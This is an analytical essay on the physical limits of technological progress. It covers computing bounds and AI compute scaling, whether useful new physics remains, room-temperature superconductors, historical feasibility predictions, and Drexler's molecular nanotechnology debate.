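In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute under any design. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one clearly distinct state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). If E is all the energy in a kilogram (mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Vinding quotes Lloyd's rounded figure of 10⁵¹, on 10³¹ bits of memory. Lloyd said this was forty orders of magnitude faster than the computers of his time, and calculated that doubling speed every two years would close the gap in 250 years.

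That bound is almost useless to an engineer. Lloyd's computer would have to convert its whole mass into energy and hold that energy in one litre at hundreds of millions of degrees. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the heat would equal the output of about 4,000 Suns, so nearly every operation would have to be reversible. The limit is real, but nobody has a design that could approach it, just as nobody has a reactor design that could approach the limit set by E = mc². The bound does support Vinding's narrower point that exponential growth must end.

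### Software and the number of chips

Forethought also estimates how far software could improve and how many more chips people could run. It multiplies these gains by those from better chips to get the growth in effective compute.

Forethought suggests that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and guesses from the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 models that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the model's computations were as useful as a human's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude to gain. Forethought adds another four to ten because brains are not optimal learners either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, evolution found the brain's methods by blind search, and those methods had to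 work in living tissue. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

This estimate is much weaker than the one for chips, because no law of physics sets the number. The range from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude covers a factor of a million. The first five orders rest on a guess about a future model and an estimate of the brain's activity that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. That estimate also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before birth. Opinions on what AI needs differ widely. The blog post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC could run a human-level AGI, once somebody had worked out how to build it and spent a few years improving it.

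Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which better software cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three to six each year. At those rates, an improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would take 15 to 25 years. But we can't tell from a decade of rapid progress where it will stop.

The figures for chip production are based on energy supply. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, that their share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would add about nine more. The 3,000-fold estimate looks high because, if the world now uses about 20 trillion watts, it would require converting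 over half of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and even an ideal silicon–perovskite cell could convert only 43%. The larger problem is how fast energy supply could grow, which has little to do with the limits of computing.

Forethought's estimates add up to 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. More than half of the 23 comes from the guess about software.

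### Are the gains in hardware nearly over?

Tim Dettmers, a professor known for making AI models run on fewer bits per number, thinks hardware has little room left to improve. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter numbers, which have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He thinks any further change to number length would improve either speed or memory use only by making the other worse. He expects the remaining gains from better racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

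His physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the data still has to travel, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip and of the cost. A manufacturer could easily fit more arithmetic units on a chip, but the memory couldn't keep them supplied with data. The energy figures for existing hardware support this.

Prices do not support his date of 2018. Epoch AI compared chips by peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. By that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100. Some of that gain comes from matrix units, which the P100 lacked. But the 2020 A100 already had them, and the GB300 delivers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar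 as the A100 did in 2023.

Peak speed can overstate how much work chips do if they spend much of their time waiting for data. An older survey by Epoch AI found that memory had improved more slowly than arithmetic. But according to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index used to measure that capacity includes memory and communication between chips.

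Dan Fu, who leads a research team at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers that AI developers use existing chips poorly. Large training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and trained models often run at less than 10%. Training at peak speed would be about five times as fast on the same hardware. But part of the lost speed comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes, and developers can get this speedup only once.

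Dettmers also thinks that AI companies can scale up for only one or two more years. Each equal gain in performance takes several times more computing power, and he argues that cheaper chips no longer offset this, so costs now grow exponentially. Epoch AI's data partly support him. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, spending grew about 1.7-fold. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for decades, but it was still growing in late 2026.

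Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, or about 65,000-fold over eight years. Vinding's claim that growth in training compute stopped after 2018 is now out of date.

### The brain as a benchmark

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that the human brain is already close to the best energy efficiency that an ordinary, irreversible computer could achieve. He also disputes the claim that an AI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. If the brain is already near the limit, an AI could not quickly redesign itself to be a million times as efficient as a brain.

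Landauer's limit alone doesn't support this. Forethought's 10²⁴ operations over 30 years work out to about 10¹⁵ a second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is several times better than Forethought's figure for today's chips, but 600,000 times below its figure for the limit. Cannell's argument depends mainly on the energy used by wiring. He treats a wire as a chain of steps about a nanometre long and assumes that each step must use roughly Landauer's minimum energy. Sending a signal a millimetre would then need a million times that minimum, and much of the brain's energy use would be unavoidable.

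Critics, including a blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil, dispute the efficiency claim. One objection is that a wire does not erase and rewrite the bit at every nanometre, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum per step. The formula for charging a wire supports this objection. At 0.1 volts, an ordinary chip wire uses about 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre, a third of Cannell's supposed minimum. Light is far more efficient over long distances, since a pulse in the new hollow fibre loses only 2% of its energy per kilometre. But light cannot replace the shortest wires, because its wavelength is much longer than they are.

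Cannell's minimum is therefore not a law of physics, but it may be roughly right for conventional hardware. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible chip of the present type is only about a hundred times the brain's figure, and both numbers could easily be off by a factor of ten.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two larger brains. That is a limit on how much energy the body can provide, so it does not apply to a machine with a power line. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is as much power as 1.5 billion brains use.

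## Is there useful physics left to discover?

The limits on engines, materials and computers follow from laws that physicists already know, so an undiscovered force or particle might in principle remove some of those limits. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks there is almost no chance of that. In a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), he claimed that the basic laws behind ordinary matter are all known, and he gave the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). The claim covers biology, chemistry and technology, but Carroll does not think physics as a whole is nearly finished.

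### Why a strong new force would already have shown up

Carroll starts from quantum field theory, which treats particles and forces as disturbances in fields that fill space. What he calls the Core Theory describes the known fields by combining the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak gravitational fields.

The Core Theory comes with a stated range, whereas nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail, and astronomers found out from the orbit of Mercury. The Core Theory should hold as long as the energy of each colliding particle stays below a cutoff, which Carroll sets at 10¹¹ electronvolts because accelerators have thoroughly explored energies up to that level. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts. The fusion of two heavy hydrogen nuclei releases 18 million electronvolts, which is still less than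 1/5,000 of the cutoff.

Within that range, the theory could be wrong in two ways. First, the known fields might behave differently from what the equations predict, but corrections from unknown high-energy physics should shrink at least in proportion to the energy divided by the cutoff. For a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts, that ratio is one part in ten billion. This assumes that the corrections don't have enormous coefficients, which is expected but not proven, though experiments support it.

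The other possibility is an unknown field, for which Carroll relies on crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X affects electrons by exchanging a particle Y with them. Crossing symmetry relates the probability of this interaction to that of another, in which an incoming particle becomes an outgoing antiparticle and vice versa. In the second interaction, an electron and its antiparticle annihilate into a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X. Collisions between ordinary particles can therefore produce anything that acts on ordinary matter, if they have enough energy.

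The detector doesn't even have to register X. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the decay of the Z boson, a heavy particle that exists only briefly. Each extra kind of particle it can decay into shortens its life and so widens the spread of its measured energy. The results fit 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and physicists know of three. The results therefore rule out any unknown particle up to about 40 times as heavy as a proton that interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos are almost irrelevant to daily life, since only about one of all those that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with the body.

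Heavier particles may be beyond the reach of accelerators, but they cannot be common, because together they can't outweigh dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers detect through its gravity. If each particle had a mass of 10¹² electronvolts, about that of a thousand protons, there could be at most one per three litres of space near the Sun, whereas a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

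A field could also act too weakly on single particles for a collider to detect, yet have an effect that adds up over large objects, as gravity's does. Laboratory tests rule out any such force stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the electric force.

The weakest theoretical part of the argument is probably crossing symmetry. Mizera (2021), in *Bounds on Crossing Symmetry*, notes that the general proofs cover only collisions in which two particles turn into two or three, and that they assume there are no massless particles, although the photon is one. According to *Crossing symmetry including non planar diagrams in perturbative QFT* (2025), deriving crossing symmetry from basic principles is still an open problem. But Carroll's case has two particles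 going in and two coming out, and crossing symmetry follows directly in the simplest calculations of that kind. The gap in the proof therefore gives little reason to expect a useful new force.

Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) objects that leading thinkers in many periods, including ancient Greece and the time after Newton, could have made the same claim. Carroll answers that earlier theories did not specify the range in which they applied. Another difference is that physicists in 1890 could not explain everyday facts such as why the Sun shines or why atoms are stable, whereas today's known gaps concern things like black holes, the first moments of the universe, dark matter and the quantum theory of gravity.

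Carroll also lists ways in which the whole framework could be wrong. For example, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, and so arise in a brain but not in a melon. He knows of no careful study of that idea and sees little reason to pursue it.

Willems thinks the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last new particle or force to find a use in technology. He argues that particles still to be found would either need multi-billion-dollar accelerators and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. This part of the argument is less secure, because a particle can be too rare to matter in daily life and still be valuable to whoever collects it. Some unproven theories predict magnetic monopoles, very heavy particles that could make protons decay and release most of the protons' mass as energy. A supply of monopoles could close most of the thousandfold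 gap between the energy fission releases per kilogram of fuel and the limit set by E = mc². But nobody has found one, and Willems is right that the burden of proof lies with those who expect new physics to rescue progress.

### Known laws with unknown consequences

Carroll's argument doesn't support a plateau, because people can know the laws without knowing everything they allow us to build. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, but that their equations were too complicated to solve. Transistors, lasers and LEDs all came later, and none needed a new law.

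The equations are hard to solve because the electrons in a material all affect one another. An exact description of 300 interacting electron spins can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so physicists use approximations. These work well for many materials and badly for others.

Superconductivity shows how long it can take to work out the consequences of known laws. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Physicists had the necessary quantum equations by the late 1920s, but nobody explained the effect until 1957. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at much higher temperatures in copper oxides. Forty years later, physicists have no agreed explanation for it and are still working out which effects help. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) reports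 new evidence that the pseudogap, a partial loss of the energy levels open to electrons in these materials, seems to compete with superconductivity rather than foster it.

### Could a superconductor work at room temperature?

In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which flow without resistance until heat breaks them up. Light atoms vibrate faster and so permit higher temperatures. A stronger pull between the electrons and the vibrations also helps, but only up to a point. Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan (2024), in *Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc*, calculate that beyond a certain strength the metal becomes unstable. From this they derive a limit for stable materials:

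maximum temperature = 600 kelvin / √A,

where A is the atomic mass of the lightest element in the material. For hydrogen this gives 600 kelvin, and for oxygen 150. Room temperature is about 293 kelvin, so they conclude that only hydrogen compounds, including those of its heavy form deuterium, could be stable superconductors there. For metastable materials, which last only because something blocks their decay, they replace 600 with 950. By that formula even a lithium compound could reach about 360 kelvin, although nothing guarantees that a real one would come close.

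Other theorists are less sure that firm limits exist. Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, constructed mathematical models that exceed several earlier proposed limits. Semenok and colleagues argue that their own limit holds against one of the methods used in these models, combining many kinds of vibration. Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2024), in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature*, use the constants of nature to estimate a ceiling of roughly 100 to 1,000 kelvin, too wide a range to show whether superconductivity is possible at room temperature. The formula above also applies only where vibrations bind the electrons, and many physicists think something else binds them in copper oxides.

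| Year | Material | Superconducting below | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 K | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury barium calcium copper oxide | 133 K | Ordinary |
| 2026 | The same oxide after sudden release from pressure | 151 K | Ordinary |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250 K | 1.8 million atmospheres |
| 2025 | Lanthanum scandium hydride | 298 K (preprint) | 2.6 million atmospheres |

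The record temperature for superconductivity under high pressure is already room temperature. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, October 2025 preprint) reports superconductivity in a compound made by squeezing a lanthanum–scandium alloy and a source of hydrogen between two diamonds and heating them with a laser. Theorists had predicted that the compound would become superconducting at 296 kelvin under slightly lower pressure. The resistance fell to zero in two of the samples, and magnetic fields lowered the transition temperature, as they should in a superconductor. But the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the team to measure whether they expelled magnetic fields, the other standard test.

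Caution makes sense because journals have retracted similar claims, including two in *Nature*. A 2026 theory paper, *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24*, treats the result as established and offers an explanation for it, but does not repeat the experiment.

The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure had stood since 1993. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it by 18 degrees with the same material (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). They squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across, cooled them to 4.2 kelvin and released the pressure suddenly, which preserved part of the temperature increase that the pressure had produced. One sample showed a possible transition at 172 kelvin, but they could not reproduce it.

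In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*, Ching-Wu Chu, who led the work with Liangzi Deng, said the method shows that a high-pressure state can survive without pressure. For a room-temperature superconductor, that state would also have to survive at room temperature. One sample's transition temperature had risen from 133 to 147 kelvin, but it fell to 143 when the team warmed the sample, losing almost a third of the gain. Hydrogen compounds may be harder to preserve. The new one starts to break down below about 1.9 million atmospheres, and lanthanum hydride loses hydrogen below about 1.4 million.

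A practical material would probably need a transition temperature above 293 kelvin, because superconductors carry little current near the transition. The book *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* estimates that large-scale use would require a transition temperature of about 450 kelvin. The material would also have to be cheap and easy to form into wire. Copper oxides that superconduct in liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, have existed since 1987, but they carry very little of the world's electricity, partly because they are brittle and expensive to make into cable.

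Nobody knows whether a room-temperature superconductor can exist at ordinary pressure, because theory works best for the least practical materials. Physicists can calculate the behaviour of many hydrogen compounds, but the best of them superconduct only under enormous pressure. Copper oxides superconduct without it, but physicists have no reliable way to calculate which variant would be best. There are also a vast number of materials to search, since eighty elements can form about 1.6 million different groups of four, and each group allows many proportions and crystal structures. Willems may be right that no such superconductor exists, but failing to find one among a small fraction of these possibilities is weak evidence for that.

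### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch is much more hopeful. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if some change to matter stayed out of reach no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity of nature, and natural law explains such regularities. A law would therefore forbid the change.

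This is a good reply to anyone who calls a technology impossible only because nobody knows how to build it, but we can't use it to determine in advance what is possible. For example, if no arrangement of atoms superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the known laws already rule out such a material, and we haven't worked that out yet.

Critics object that the principle also leaves out cost and time. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues turned tiny amounts of bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator. The laws of physics allowed it and the researchers had the knowledge, but Seaborg estimated that an ounce made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Deutsch could answer that better knowledge often makes things cheaper, but the price cannot fall below the cost of the energy and materials, and acquiring the knowledge may take centuries. The principle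 therefore counts against some versions of the ceiling argument but does not affect the search argument. It also does not explain why we have detected no alien civilizations, which some writers take as evidence of a low ceiling.

### How well have people judged possibility from theory?

People who work out from known physics whether a future machine is possible are doing exploratory engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the classic success, and his equation shows why he could be confident:

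change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the time spent fighting gravity. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so a rocket using them must start out 12 times as heavy as it ends up. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would have to start out about 73,000 times as heavy. A moderate error in either exhaust speed would not have changed the conclusion that gunpowder was impractical. That conclusion did not apply to every solid fuel. Later ones produced a much faster exhaust, and in 1970 Japan put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that used only solid fuel.

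Epoch AI's other example of a successful prediction is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio and telephone signals through three satellites, made about 19 years before the technology arrived. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can cover nearly the whole planet. Clarke was right about the orbit but expected crews to live on the satellites.

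In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrongly argued that a flying machine able to carry a person would need some new metal or new force. He was right that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy while giving it only four times the wing area. But lift grows with the square of speed, so flying 1.4 times as fast makes up the difference. The Wright brothers flew two years later with a light petrol engine.

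In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, which was firing protons at atoms. Each hit released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used more energy than it released. Neutrons, which have no electric charge, enter nuclei much more easily, and when one splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on this principle in 1942.

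Both men had good reasons to reject the methods they knew, but they treated those methods as the only ones. One workable design is enough to show that something is possible, so a claim that it is impossible has to cover every design. Claims that follow from a general law do cover every design, which is why nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine despite centuries of attempts.

We can't tell from these examples how often such judgements are right. Epoch AI admits that it picked its successes to make a point and that a list including the failures might be far less encouraging. Lists of mistaken sceptics are selective too, because people remember Newcomb and forget the many engineers who correctly said that an invention would not work. Some designs also fail even though no law of physics rules them out. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered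 aircraft but never flew one under nuclear power.

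## Could molecular machines do what industry and biology cannot?

Molecular nanotechnology is the most ambitious piece of exploratory engineering so far. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out from known physics how a factory could build products by moving molecules into place one at a time. He described the design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that followed his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). Nobody has built such a factory, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) treats nanotechnology as the last and fastest stage of industrial growth.

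### Factories that place molecules

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that favour the desired reaction. In Drexler's proposal, an arm or conveyor would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece, press it there until a bond formed, and withdraw. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. It would happen in a vacuum so that no stray molecule could interfere. Small machines would make small parts, and larger machines would join the parts until the product was big enough to pick up.

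The machines would be made of diamond or similarly stiff materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's design for an arm 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms.

Many people associate Drexler with the tiny mobile "assemblers" he imagined in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which could copy themselves and build almost anything. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a foundation that investigated the subject, that his factories would not include a universal assembler. He also considers his analysis of the factories more certain than his analysis of assemblers.

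According to Open Philanthropy, his main claims in 1992 were that each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and a second factory in about the same time.

The first claim is plausible because small machines don't have far to move. An arm that travels 100 nanometres at 10 centimetres a second, slower than walking pace, arrives in a millionth of a second. The second claim follows from the first. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, building the kilogram in 10,000 seconds takes 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. Freitas and Merkle estimate that each arm, including its supports, contains about 10⁷ atoms, so all the arms together would weigh less than a gram.

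The factory would not save much energy per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle, who favour the idea, call such assembly very inefficient. They assume that forming each bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom and 56 megajoules per kilogram of diamond. That is about as much energy as making aluminium takes today and four times as much as making steel. A better process could use less, but if the carbon came from carbon dioxide, the minimum set by Gibbs free energy would still be about 33 megajoules per kilogram. The advantage would be in the product, because a flawless diamond part could be much lighter than a steel part of the same strength.

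### Can an arm hold a molecule still enough?

At room temperature, heat makes every part of a machine jitter. An arm that bends behaves like a spring, and thermal motion gives a spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The energy in a bent spring is half its stiffness times the square of the displacement. Setting the two equal gives the typical distance by which the tip strays:

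positional spread = √(kT / stiffness).

A tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves 0.1 nanometres under a force of one billionth of a newton. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the spread in the tip's position is 0.02 nanometres. That is about an eighth of the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

That is precise enough for most attempts to succeed, but Drexler wants a far lower error rate. Freitas and Merkle report his calculated rate as possibly one in 10¹⁵ operations. Suppose an attempt fails whenever the tip is off by at least half a bond length in one direction. With a spread of 0.02 nanometres, about one in 6,500 attempts fails. To reduce that to one in 10¹⁵, the spread must be an eighth of the permitted error, which requires a stiffness of about 45 newtons per metre.

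A solid diamond rod with the dimensions of Drexler's arm would have a stiffness of roughly 120 newtons per metre. A real arm is hollow and has joints, so it would bend more easily, but the required stiffness is still achievable. A protein rod of the same size would be about a thousand times less stiff, and heat would make its tip stray by 0.19 nanometres, more than a bond length, which is why Drexler needs diamond. Cooling also reduces this movement, which is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so it is almost nine times smaller at 4 kelvin than at 300.

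A simple machine could tolerate a higher error rate. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's minimal assembler, which has about 100 moving parts and 2 × 10⁷ atoms and could work with one error in 10⁸ operations. If each atom took one operation to place, an assembler copying itself would make 0.2 errors on average, and about four in five copies would have no errors.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers

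A molecule in the right place can still react in the wrong way. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this made Drexler's machines impossible. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises the two objections he raised in 2001. The "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would have to control about ten atoms at once, and there wasn't room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and couldn't be released.

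Drexler and Smalley debated in a chemistry magazine (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that his machines had no fingers for gripping individual atoms. The atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to each other, so a machine can hold the whole molecule instead. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, also work without fingers.

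Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work only in water and so can't make anything unstable in water. Living things have never made silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. Drexler answered that his factories would bring molecules together with conveyors and arms, not enzymes, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart unless they were meant to react.

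Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water, and industry already grew diamond and silicon from gases. Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

Smalley's last objection was stronger. He said that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions reliable enough for mechanosynthesis would be "a very, very short list". Drexler could accept a short list, because diamond parts need only a few kinds of reaction repeated many times, but each reaction would have to work almost perfectly.

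The sticky-fingers problem also persisted in a different form. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the computational physicist and forum writer titotal, examines a simulated tool for adding pairs of carbon atoms to diamond. The tool is a cage of carbon atoms in which two germanium atoms hold the pair. When the tool touches the diamond, the pair readily bonds to the surface, releasing about 3 electronvolts, and is then attached to both the tool and the diamond. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind takes about 5 electronvolts, which the arm moving the tool could supply. But pulling the pair off the diamond takes less energy, so the pair tends to come away with the tool.

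In the simulations, the germanium tool failed in four out of five attempts, and a silicon version failed in all of them. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The first study also found that two tools would fuse if their carbon pairs met. Keeping the tools in separate compartments could prevent that, but it would complicate a factory with billions of them.

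### Friction, surfaces and Brownian motion

The physicist Richard Jones raised different objections in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* and in later writing. He is certain that molecular machines can work, since cells are full of them, but he has doubts about making them rigid.

One of Drexler's concerns is friction. Shrinking a machine's dimensions a millionfold gives it a million times as much surface for its volume, so losses where parts slide past each other matter much more. His solution in *Nanosystems* is to choose surfaces whose atoms don't line up, so that the forces from their bumps nearly cancel. In 2004 physicists in Leiden measured this effect by sliding a tiny flake of graphite over more graphite. Friction almost vanished when they turned the flake out of line with the surface underneath. But the flake slid slowly, and Drexler's machines would have to run at up to a billion cycles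 a second.

Jones also doubts that small diamond parts would keep their intended shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than those inside, so they may shift and bond with each other, a process called surface reconstruction. A diamond cube one nanometre across has only about 180 atoms, most of them at the surface. Capping every free bond with hydrogen prevents much of this shifting. But the machine has to remove some of the hydrogen to add new atoms, which makes the surface least stable where the machine is working.

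Every bearing, gear and conveyor, like the arm, has to be stiff enough to resist Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by heat. Proteins are floppy and use the jostling, which carries molecules to them and helps them change shape. Jones therefore thinks engineers at this scale would do better to copy biology.

Rintamaki, who wants to do the experiments himself, says *Nanosystems* already answers Jones rigorously on positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction. Its answer on positional uncertainty is convincing, as the calculation above suggests, but its answers on mechanosynthesis and error correction depend on calculations that nobody has been able to test in a working machine.

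The US National Academies reached a similar judgement in 2006, in a review requested by Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it would not rely on them, and wrote that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

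Open Philanthropy consulted five people who knew the subject. Most of them found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but they disagreed about the timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a transformative version might take a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on a route. Jones and two other scientists expected it to take longer.

### What laboratories have built

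The experiments began with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the current between them. In 1990 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important results in the field because it demonstrated the kind of chemistry Drexler had proposed.

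Diamond proved much harder. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build diamond structures atom by atom and then run many tools in parallel. According to titotal, the group expected to do this by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It published about a dozen peer-reviewed papers, all theoretical or computational as far as titotal could tell.

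Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas in detail. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had managed to image the necessary diamond surface atom by atom, and without an image nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The theorists had not foreseen how hard the surface would be to image, so the tools they had simulated for diamond were useless to Moriarty's team. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip.

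In 2023 titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that, at its current rate, molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived. New experiments have since made part of that assessment outdated. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the upside-down scanning tunneling microscope they use. Its probe is a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules stand on the surface beneath it. Each molecule is both a tool and a tip that images the chip. In the first demonstration, a molecule pulled a hydrogen atom off a chosen silicon atom. The transfer released about 2 electronvolts, so the hydrogen was unlikely to go back.

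*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) goes further and describes adding carbon to the chip. The tool, a small diamond-like cage with three legs, holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The researchers first remove the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair reactive. They also use a tool to remove hydrogen from the chip where they want to build. Then they bring the chip and the carbon pair together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, less than half the length of the pair, and take an image after each step to see whether the pair has moved to the chip. Finally, they inspect the result with a fresh tool.

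In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), the same kind of tool can add atoms or remove them. When the tool withdraws, it may leave the carbon pair on the chip, or it may keep the pair and pull a silicon atom off with it. That makes the tool more versatile, since building things will require both adding and removing atoms. But Smalley's worry about sticking is still relevant, because the researchers have to find conditions that reliably produce the outcome they want.

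These results show that mechanosynthesis with carbon works on silicon at 4 kelvin, which is still very far from what Drexler claimed. At one operation a minute, placing the 2 × 10⁷ atoms of his minimal assembler would take 38 years, and checking whether the error rate was as low as one in 10⁸ would take about 190 years. Both would become practical if many tools worked in parallel, but nobody has yet built the machinery for that. Rintamaki lists the milestones after a first reaction as a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. As of 2024, no mechanosynthetic motor existed.

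### Machines made of DNA and protein

The other route begins with molecules that assemble themselves in water. In 1981 Drexler proposed designing new proteins to hold reactive molecules in position. He still prefers to start with soft machines and use them to build stiffer ones.

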